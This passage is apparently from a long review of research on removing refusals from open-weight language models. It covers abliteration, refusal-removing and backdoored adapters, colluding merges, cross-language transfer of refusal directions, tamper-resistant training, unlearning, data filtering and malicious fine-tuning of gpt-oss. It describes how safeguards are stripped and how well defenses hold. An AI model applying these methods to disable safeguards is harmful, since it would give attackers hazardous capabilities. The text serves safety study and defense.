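Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal in the Llama model draws on broad moral content, while refusal in OLMo responds mainly to a narrow signal of harm. This is plausible but tentative, because the main experiment on OLMo used only 42 pairs of requests, and OLMo refused just 25% of harmful requests to begin with, so there was less refusal to remove.

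Removing the refusal direction might also change a model's capacity for introspection, here meaning its ability to report that researchers have inserted a concept into its activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the mechanisms for introspection and refusal are in tension in many current models.

### Decisions on a task with no refusals

Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested that, apart from refusals, an edited model behaves and chats much as before. Standard tests could easily miss a difference because they measure whether a model can find the right answer, not which way it leans when no answer is clearly right. Fafuła (2026) set out to measure those leanings in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*.

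Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund in which AI models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. In the study, each model played a research director who read analysts' reports and a debate transcript, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. It also had to give its confidence, what would change its prediction, and one sentence of honest criticism of its decision. Weekly share prices are nearly unpredictable, so any consistent difference between two models would reflect their tendencies rather than their skill.

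The study compared two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, with abliterated copies from a single publisher. Fafuła gave all four models the same instructions and evidence on 60 companies over 18 weeks, and ran each case five times. That made 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The two unedited models never refused in their 10,800 decisions.

| Effect of the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
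| Share of predictions that a price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words of concession, such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. Fafuła predicted this before collecting the data and registered the prediction publicly, which makes it the best-supported result. The 95% confidence intervals for the increase were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen.

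The edited models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the Polish market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The market rose during most of the period, but that can't explain the gap, because the edited and original models were given the same evidence. The added optimism did not improve their investment results. The edited Gemma model did better than its original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected of a model that bets on rises more often.

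After the edit, Gemma's average stated confidence fell very slightly, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Qwen's average confidence changed much more, and it rose. Qwen also chose longer time horizons more often, picking the shortest one in about 55% of cases, down from about 95%. The edited models were about as consistent as the originals when given the same case again.

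The other findings are weaker. Fafuła had also predicted that the edited models would make fewer decisions with very low confidence, but almost no decisions from any of the four models fell below the threshold set in advance. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after looking at the data, and also added the list of uncertainty words late, although the plan had been to settle it beforehand. Fafuła reports these departures from the plan and treats the results on wording as exploratory.

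The edit probably did not simply make the models worse at following instructions. Every answer had the required format, and the two Qwen models performed almost identically on the other checks. The edited Gemma model named a specific event or price that would change its answer 85% of the time, down from 95%, but that drop seems too small to account for the other differences.

Fafuła also rejects the idea that an uncensored model merely speaks more freely, because the original models had refused nothing in this task and greater freedom should have raised confidence in both. The lack of refusals doesn't quite settle the question, since safety training could make a model generally cautious even when it doesn't refuse, and the edit might remove some of that caution. This could explain the fewer words of doubt, but not Gemma's lower confidence.

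Fafuła also had trouble with the altered copies. The publisher's version of Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first set of results and reran that model. An earlier pilot had compared copies quantized in different ways, and part of its main finding reversed once Fafuła used unquantized ones. People who download an altered model can therefore get accidental changes along with the intended one.

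The results cover one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. The optimism might be a general positivity unrelated to investing. Both altered copies came from the same publisher, who has not fully disclosed how it makes them, and Fafuła did not test an edit of similar size in an unrelated direction. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from removing the refusal direction and how much from the publisher's method. The distinction matters little in practice to someone using one of these copies as an agent, since its decisions will have shifted either way.

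## 2023 to 2026: how far a safety-removing component carries to other models

Someone who has removed one model's refusals might hope to reuse the result on others, since developers often release new versions and many people run a fine-tuned or merged descendant rather than the original. A file needs only matching dimensions to load on another model without an error, but whether it also removes refusals there usually depends on how closely the two models are related. With some published techniques, only the method carries over, and someone has to apply it again to each new model.

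### Loading and working

An adapter's correction, *BA*, must have the same dimensions as the matrix it adjusts, so an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can't attach to one that is 5,120 by 5,120. If the dimensions match, the file loads even if it doesn't suit the model. *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes both outcomes after a provider updates the model underneath an adapter. The service either crashes with an error about mismatched shapes or keeps running and gives worse answers without an error.

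A component made for one model may fail on another with matching dimensions, because separately trained models can represent the same feature along different directions. Suppose one model represents refusal along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the directions are at right angles. An edit that suppresses the first direction would not affect the second model's refusals. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's directions much less than training a new model from scratch would, so a component is more likely to work on a fine-tuned descendant of the model it was made for.

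Mismatches are common enough to cause trouble in ordinary research. *Audit Before You Merge*, by Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, found adapters on public sharing sites that were made for a different version of the base model, with nothing to indicate it, and others whose corrections were so close to zero that they did almost nothing. Two of the four candidate adapters checked for a Mistral model failed. Adapters that pass can still interfere with one another. Simply adding four of them to Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 10.5 points on a math test and 18.3 points on a coding test. None of these adapters involved refusals, but one that removes refusals would face the same obstacles.

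### Fine-tuned descendants

There is little evidence on what happens when a refusal-removing adapter is attached to a fine-tuned descendant. The closest test is in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments. It added a malicious adapter to two small chat models that each already had an adapter for answering yes-or-no questions. On 99 jailbreak prompts, the Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. The Llama model had refused only 0–2% of the prompts beforehand, so its result is not evidence of the malicious adapter's effect.

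Even the Qwen result is only partial evidence on whether a safety-removing component carries over to other models. A task adapter changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. The malicious adapter also contained a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a secret trigger, so it may not behave like an adapter that simply removes refusals. In addition, the survey counted refusals by keyword search. *LoRATK*, the paper that the attack comes from, reported that a single backdoor adapter kept its hidden behavior when merged with several task adapters.

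As the Llama result also shows, a descendant may have few refusals left to remove, which is a common problem with such tests. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) treats a lack of refusals as a general property of models with an adapter for a specialist subject. That is too sweeping for chat models, since Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning caused only a partial loss of safety. But a tester who doesn't first measure the descendant's refusal rate may blame the added adapter for damage that was already there.

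Adapters can also make a model safer. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025), adding a safety adapter to a model with a task adapter greatly reduced the model's harmful answers in all 11 categories tested.

### From one language to another

A refusal direction found with English requests usually works in other languages on the same model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful test requests into 13 languages and used a classifier to judge the answers. Suppressing the English direction made models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families much more compliant in every language. In three of the models, directions found with German, Chinese or Thai requests each raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages in which the model had originally refused reliably.

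Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, because the three models already answered 57 to 83% of harmful requests in it. Suppressing the English direction still raised the Gemma model's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unaltered model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Suppressing the English direction brought compliance close to 100% in all four languages, and suppressing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well. Suppressing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only to 6%, and suppressing the Tajik direction raised it to 33%.

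Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik had little room to rise, so Ivanova calculated the share of the remaining room that each direction closed:

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

For the English direction and Belarusian requests, this gives (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.99. For the Bashkir direction and Bashkir requests, it gives −1.30, because compliance fell from 88% to 72%. That result is so far below zero partly because the formula divides the drop by the 12 points that compliance could have risen.

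Ivanova concluded that directions from languages in which a model rarely refuses are too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably in any language. This is plausible because those languages provide few refusals from which to measure a direction. However, the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, but errors in the Bashkir or Tajik versions may have affected the results.

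Strengthening the English direction was less effective at restoring refusals. It cut compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but the model still answered 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. An edit developed in English can therefore remove whatever refusals a model has in these languages, but strengthening refusals the same way only partly protects their speakers.

### From one model to another

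Moving a direction between models is harder, even within a family. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examined directions associated with harmful tool calls in three pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family: Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, Ministral 3 with 8 and 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. A tool call is a model's request for other software to act, such as to publish a post or change a setting. A response counted as a violation if it proposed a harmful call, even if its text contained a refusal.

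The two sibling models' activations use different coordinates, so the researchers had to translate a direction from one model to the other, which required access to the larger model. In one example, the larger Ministral model normally refused to screen out job candidates who had attended public schools or lived in poor neighborhoods. With the translated direction, it proposed a tool call to screen them out.

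The same kind of intervention can make a model safer. In the smaller Llama model, a direction based on five other languages reduced violations in Arabic by about 22 percentage points. The Qwen results are less dependable because the data for choosing where to intervene contained only two harmful responses, both from closely related scenarios.

None of this research demonstrates a finished component that removes refusals across unrelated model families. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) comes closest. Refusals fell from 98% to 2% in one transfer between the Qwen and Ministral families and from 95% to 14% in another. But Cristofano rebuilt the edit inside each receiving model, so it is a method rather than a file that people can attach to any model. The paper is also unclear about one model it tested, which it calls gpt-oss-20b, the name of an OpenAI model, but describes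 in a note as an anonymized internal research model.

### Merges with an unsafe ingredient

Merging models can spread unsafe behavior even when no one transfers a refusal direction or attaches a refusal-removing adapter. In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and co-authors found that popular merging methods could pass on a model's poor safety along with its expertise. They proposed using safety examples to help calculate how much of each model to include, so that the merged model keeps both refusals and skills.

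This inheritance can vary by degrees when a chat model is merged with its own base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes such merges for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ranging from mostly chat model to mostly base model. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the base models' level of 43 to 60%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62%. This fits the view that refusal training mostly affects a model's willingness to answer, although a test of toxic language measures refusals only indirectly.

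The paper argues that these merges add no new risk, because the base models are already public and a merge is at least as safe as its base. But a merged model might refuse as rarely as its base and still give clearer help, because it keeps some of the chat model's training and so follows instructions better. The argument also does not apply when a developer publishes only the chat version.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

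Two components can also weaken refusals together when neither does so alone. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 2, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 4.8. An adapter that lowers the signal by 1.5 leaves it at 3.3, so the model still refuses. A second adapter with the same effect also looks safe on its own. With both attached, the signal drops to 1.8 and the model complies.

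Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, describes an attack with a similar result in its database entry on the paper *Colluding LoRA*. Each adapter alone works well at its advertised task, such as math, and leaves the model's refusals in place. When a user combines them, the model complies with harmful requests without any jailbreak. The likely victim is someone who wanted both skills and did not know the combination was unsafe, since a person who wants a model without refusals has simpler ways to get one.

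*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for whole models. The researchers altered pairs of models from three families so that merging each pair would produce an unsafe model, then tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced harmful answers, with two figures where there are two ingredient models.

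| Family | Original ingredients | Merge of originals | Altered ingredients | Merge of altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3%, 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1%, 26.2% | 85.4% |

Merging the originals did little harm, so the alterations caused the large increases. But the altered models that went into the merges were more conspicuous than Li and colleagues suggest. Three of the six had harmful-answer rates more than 20 percentage points above those of their originals. All six lost between 5.3 and 16.0 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Only the Mistral pair and one Llama 3 model would have passed a comparison of harmful answers before and after alteration.

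The attack's strength also depended on how the models were merged. It was weaker when one model dominated the merge, and in one Mistral test this cut the rate of harmful answers to 46.9%. In a Llama 3 test, the rate fell to 14.2% when the merging method discarded most of each model's changes. Where Li and colleagues had not fixed the merging settings in advance, they chose those that produced the highest rate of harmful answers, so people merging models for other reasons might see a smaller effect. They tested only merges of two models.

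Li and colleagues also tried Hammoud's safer merging method on the altered models. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models, which they counted as a failure because the merge was unbalanced. For safety, this outcome is fairly good, because the result is close to a single model, and each model alone was far less harmful than the full merge. However, the user would lose the other model's skills.

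### Inspecting combinations

A sharing site that tests every upload separately can miss these effects. Testing all the combinations is rarely practical, since 1,000 compatible adapters form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups or different proportions. A user only needs to test the combination they plan to run. Responsibility is also harder to assign when many people have modified a model. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different jurisdictions, and a single contributor can introduce harmful behavior.

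Several detectors look for backdoors in adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, by Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, examines an adapter's weights without running the model, which makes it practical to screen thousands of files. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors an adapter in use and rejects inputs that cause unusual spikes in its activations. Neither is designed for adapters that together weaken refusals, which need not contain a secret trigger. *LoRAScan* also warns that merging an adapter into its base model can dilute the signs of a backdoor, so it may be harder to detect what an individual adapter contributed after merging. Checking adapters before merging may miss interactions between them.

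The figures from Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how simpler checks would perform. Flagging any model whose rate of harmful answers rose by 20 points would have caught three of their six altered ingredients and missed both Mistral models. Flagging a five-point loss on MMLU would have caught all six, but would probably also raise false alarms, since ordinary fine-tuning can lower such scores. A more careful attacker might also avoid the loss.

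Some researchers try to repair a model instead. *SafeMERGE* compares a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safe version and blends in the safe layers only where the two have diverged. *You Snooze, You Lose* proposes repairing a finished adapter without any of its training data, but assumes that the adapter's publisher did not plan for the repair.

Unsafe components are easier to trace when people record which models they built on. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing them all at ten minutes each would take 13 years, before any testing. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used the models' descriptions to map which models and datasets each one came from, including the models combined in merges. Starting from known examples, their system classified 11,598 of 17,104 models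 as uncensored. That total includes base models that never had refusals to remove.

The researchers tested a random sample of 84 flagged models, and all 84 were uncensored. At 95% confidence, up to about 3.5% of flagged models could still be false alarms. The sample can't show how many uncensored models the system missed, because it contained only flagged ones. Tracing ancestry would also do little to detect an uncensored merge if none of its components had been flagged.

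## 2024 to 2026: protections meant to survive tampering

Scanning and tracing deal with models that have already been altered. Other researchers have tried to build protections into the weights, so that a model stays safe even after tampering. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such protection, as Casper and colleagues point out, so the realistic aim is to make tampering slow and expensive. Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. They also measure how much the protection reduces the model's ordinary abilities.

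### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing as it stands, whatever might happen once its weights change. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train for the changed model too. Their method, TAR, repeats a cycle. It fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the result is, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training minimizes

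*a* × (harm after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability),

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two. The second term is necessary because a model full of random numbers would resist tampering perfectly and be useless.

TAR protected refusals only slightly. After fine-tuning attacks, an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 72.5% of test requests on average, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version. TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

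TAR simulates only fine-tuning, but people can also remove refusals by abliteration, which edits out the refusal direction. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested abliteration on models protected by either TAR or SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for a Llama 3.1 model with SEAM and from 5% to 26% for one with TAR. Without either protection, the rate rose from 13% to 85%.

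These figures probably overstate what a single altered copy would do, because the researchers tried many versions of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked. TAR's result was better, but the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the unprotected model.

Kuo and colleagues proposed Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which applies the same idea to abliteration. It simulates the attack during training and adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful text. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART cut the rate of harmful answers after abliteration from 93% to 49%. The model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

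In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1, ART reduced the rate after abliteration from 99% to 65% but made no difference to fine-tuning attacks. When ART was added to TAR, the rate was 67% after abliteration and 43% after fine-tuning. This is an improvement, but not much of an obstacle, because users can repeat a request that the model refuses.

Kuo and colleagues concluded that some defenses suppress hazardous knowledge without removing it. Abliteration adds no information to a model, so the information in the edited models' answers must have been in the models before the edit. As in the 2023 fine-tuning studies, though, the grading did not show whether the answers would work.

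### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a single attack that the developer did not prepare for can give attackers access to it. If a model lacks the knowledge, it may agree to help once its refusals are removed, but then give a wrong answer. To get a right one, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes data and perhaps expertise.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. Typically, the developer assembles a "forget" set of texts on the hazardous subject and a "retain" set on other subjects, then trains the model further to disrupt its activations on the first set and keep them stable on the second. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) counts forgetting as true only if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forgotten material, and describes this as an open challenge for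 large language models.

Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not themselves dangerous, so the scores are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The table shows Tamirisa and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on the biology questions. RMU is an earlier unlearning method, and TAR here protects an unlearned model instead of a refusing one. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

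| Protection | General knowledge | Hazard-related biology | Hazard-related biology after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU lowered the biology score to close to chance and general knowledge by only 1.5 points, but fine-tuning then restored about 86% of the lost biology score. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it lowered general knowledge by 12.6 points, or 10.6 on average across the three subjects.

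Even that resistance may be overstated. Developers of defenses often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the defenses, the best methods applied after pretraining last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to seriously damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

A protected model that regains its biology score after training on biology texts may have recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by fine-tuning protected models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Models protected by circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this type, quickly regained their biology scores. The new text could not have taught them the answers, so much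 of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

Newer methods are meant to prevent this recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes one, but tests it only against attempts to retrain the lost knowledge. It also warns that practitioners may trust unlearning too much.

### Data filtering and "Deep Ignorance"

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try not to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had left out of the training data.

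Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those that appeared harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

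| Test | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models still beat chance on the multiple-choice questions, but this may partly reflect guessing from clues in the answer options. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, though some clues probably remained. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

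The filtered models might also have scored badly because filtering had removed examples of such tests. To check, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained. Refusals can't explain the low scores either, because these models had no refusal training.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining. Training on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

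O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the hazardous subjects to the training data, hoping to make the right answers harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of content. In studies that filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, while scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. This would explain why filtering can protect against a specific kind of expertise but cannot replace refusal training.

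The models were also small, and weaker than other open models of their size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about scale, using models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with up to 3 billion parameters worse at modeling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the drop was generally greater in larger models. This is encouraging, though leading language models have far more than 3 billion parameters.

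### Putting the knowledge back

A person can give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt, or connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but none of the protections survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

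This is a real gap, but the test was easy. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer with the summary at hand, so a model mainly needed to read well. Anyone who has the right paper can also read it without a model. It is harder to find the right sources, notice when they conflict and work out what they leave out. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

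Retraining is the other way to restore knowledge. The filtered models withstood retraining on 305 million tokens, but that is only about 0.06% of the amount they were originally trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

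O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle for attackers. Making the WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than these harmless stand-ins. But that sum included the questions and subjects other than biology, so an attacker could spend much less, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest might be tens of thousands of dollars. One group could also do the work and share the retrained model, so not every attacker would have to pay.

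A developer may be able to make retraining even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered data with training that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If this holds for larger models and narrower subjects, it would considerably weaken the objection about retraining. The method would not stop someone from putting the information in a prompt.

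### The cost to legitimate science

The filter in "Deep Ignorance" removed a lot of harmless biology text. Its list included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical research. On one test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher in the real training data, where hazardous documents are rarer.

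The small change in MMLU scores doesn't show how much this matters, because most of that test isn't about biology. When O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to benign biology knowledge, they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous ones. This makes sense for judging the filter's precision, but it excludes the fields whose scientists are most likely to notice the loss. The protein models raise the same problem, because vaccine and antiviral developers need to understand viral proteins.

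More precise filters would remove less useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. Vaccine researchers, for example, can also make up for some of the loss by giving the model the papers they need, but attackers can do the same just as easily, which makes filtering less secure. The developer of a closed model could offer a database of sensitive papers to trusted users only, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control which papers people give it.

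### Hacking and programming

Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. Papers about dangerous viruses use specialist vocabulary that rarely appears elsewhere, so a filter can find them. An attacker may need to read code closely, spot mistakes and work out how a program will handle unexpected input, all of which programmers also do when they fix bugs. A model trained without hacking tutorials could still generate an attack by drawing on its general training in software.

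Tamirisa and colleagues reduced Llama 3's score on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP from 46.4% to 23.6%, and tampering raised it only to 28.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 7.5 points, the smallest loss for any of the three WMDP subjects. But multiple-choice questions mostly test what a model knows about hacking, and MMLU doesn't require a model to write working programs, so these results don't show that a developer can remove hacking skill while keeping programming skill.

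Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an open question. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works best on precise facts found in few documents, hacking is a poor candidate for filtering. Developers can also train selected capabilities into separate modules and withhold those when releasing the rest of the model. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. It would also face the same difficulty, since a hacking module would have to exclude the skills that ordinary programmers need.

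### Use in released models

Of these protections, only data filtering is documented in leading open-weight models, and developers disclose little about it. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. For six families, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, developers mentioned selecting data for safety, though sometimes they meant data used after pretraining. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or unlearning, which the survey treated as one category. Developers may have used methods they did not report.

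Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI research that found one form of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggest that whether filtering works may depend on how it is done. Outsiders have trouble checking this because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues made the same complaint about every leading developer that mentioned filtering for harmful content.

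When a developer says it filtered its data for safety, it may also not mean data about weapons or hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal information before pretraining the language model Beam. The developer leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

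## 2025 to early 2026: testing models with their refusals removed

Because protections against tampering remain weak, the risk from an open-weight model depends on what it can do without its refusals. Developers have usually reported how often the released version declines unsafe requests, but in 2025 OpenAI and several outside researchers began publishing worst-case tests of models with their refusals removed.

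### Why a low score can mislead

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually count a refusal as a wrong answer. For example, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) scored AI models zero whenever they refused part of a virology task. A low score can therefore mean either that a model couldn't answer or that it refused to.

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*. If it refuses easy and hard questions equally often, its score is

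(1 − *r*) × *a*.

A model that refuses 95% of questions and gets 60% of the others right scores 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. A model that never refuses and is right 3% of the time gets the same score. Without refusals, the first model would score 60% and the second would still score 3%. A model that refuses every question scores zero, however many it could have answered correctly.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20%, while the released model scored 0% because it refused. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

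Many tests trigger few refusals because their questions look like ordinary science. Of OpenAI's own biology tests, only the one with long answers drew many refusals. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so its low scores reflected a lack of skill, at least with the tools it had. Evaluators therefore need each test's refusal rate as well as its score.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

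Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate the most harm that someone could do with the model. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The study used two kinds of "malicious fine-tuning". The first only removed refusals, by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought the refusal rate close to 0% and preserved the model's score on a test of graduate-level science. The second kind also trained the model to be better at biology or hacking. For biology, OpenAI added specialist material and practice at searching the web. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

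Removing a model's refusals is easy, but assembling good biology data to train it on takes more expertise than a beginner is likely to have, as Wallace and colleagues note. Testing a model with both changes can't show how much danger comes from removing refusals alone, so OpenAI also reported results for a version with only its refusals removed. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which suggests that a less expert attacker could get much of it too.

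OpenAI compared the fully trained model with a version of its closed model o3 that complied with harmful requests. It also tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
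| Finding errors in lab protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in lab protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. In four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

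The comparison with other open models was not quite even, because OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss. It used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the other models' refusals, so it probably underestimated what they could do in the worst case. That would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

OpenAI's training for hacking, which used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, achieved little. In these puzzles, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the scores stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

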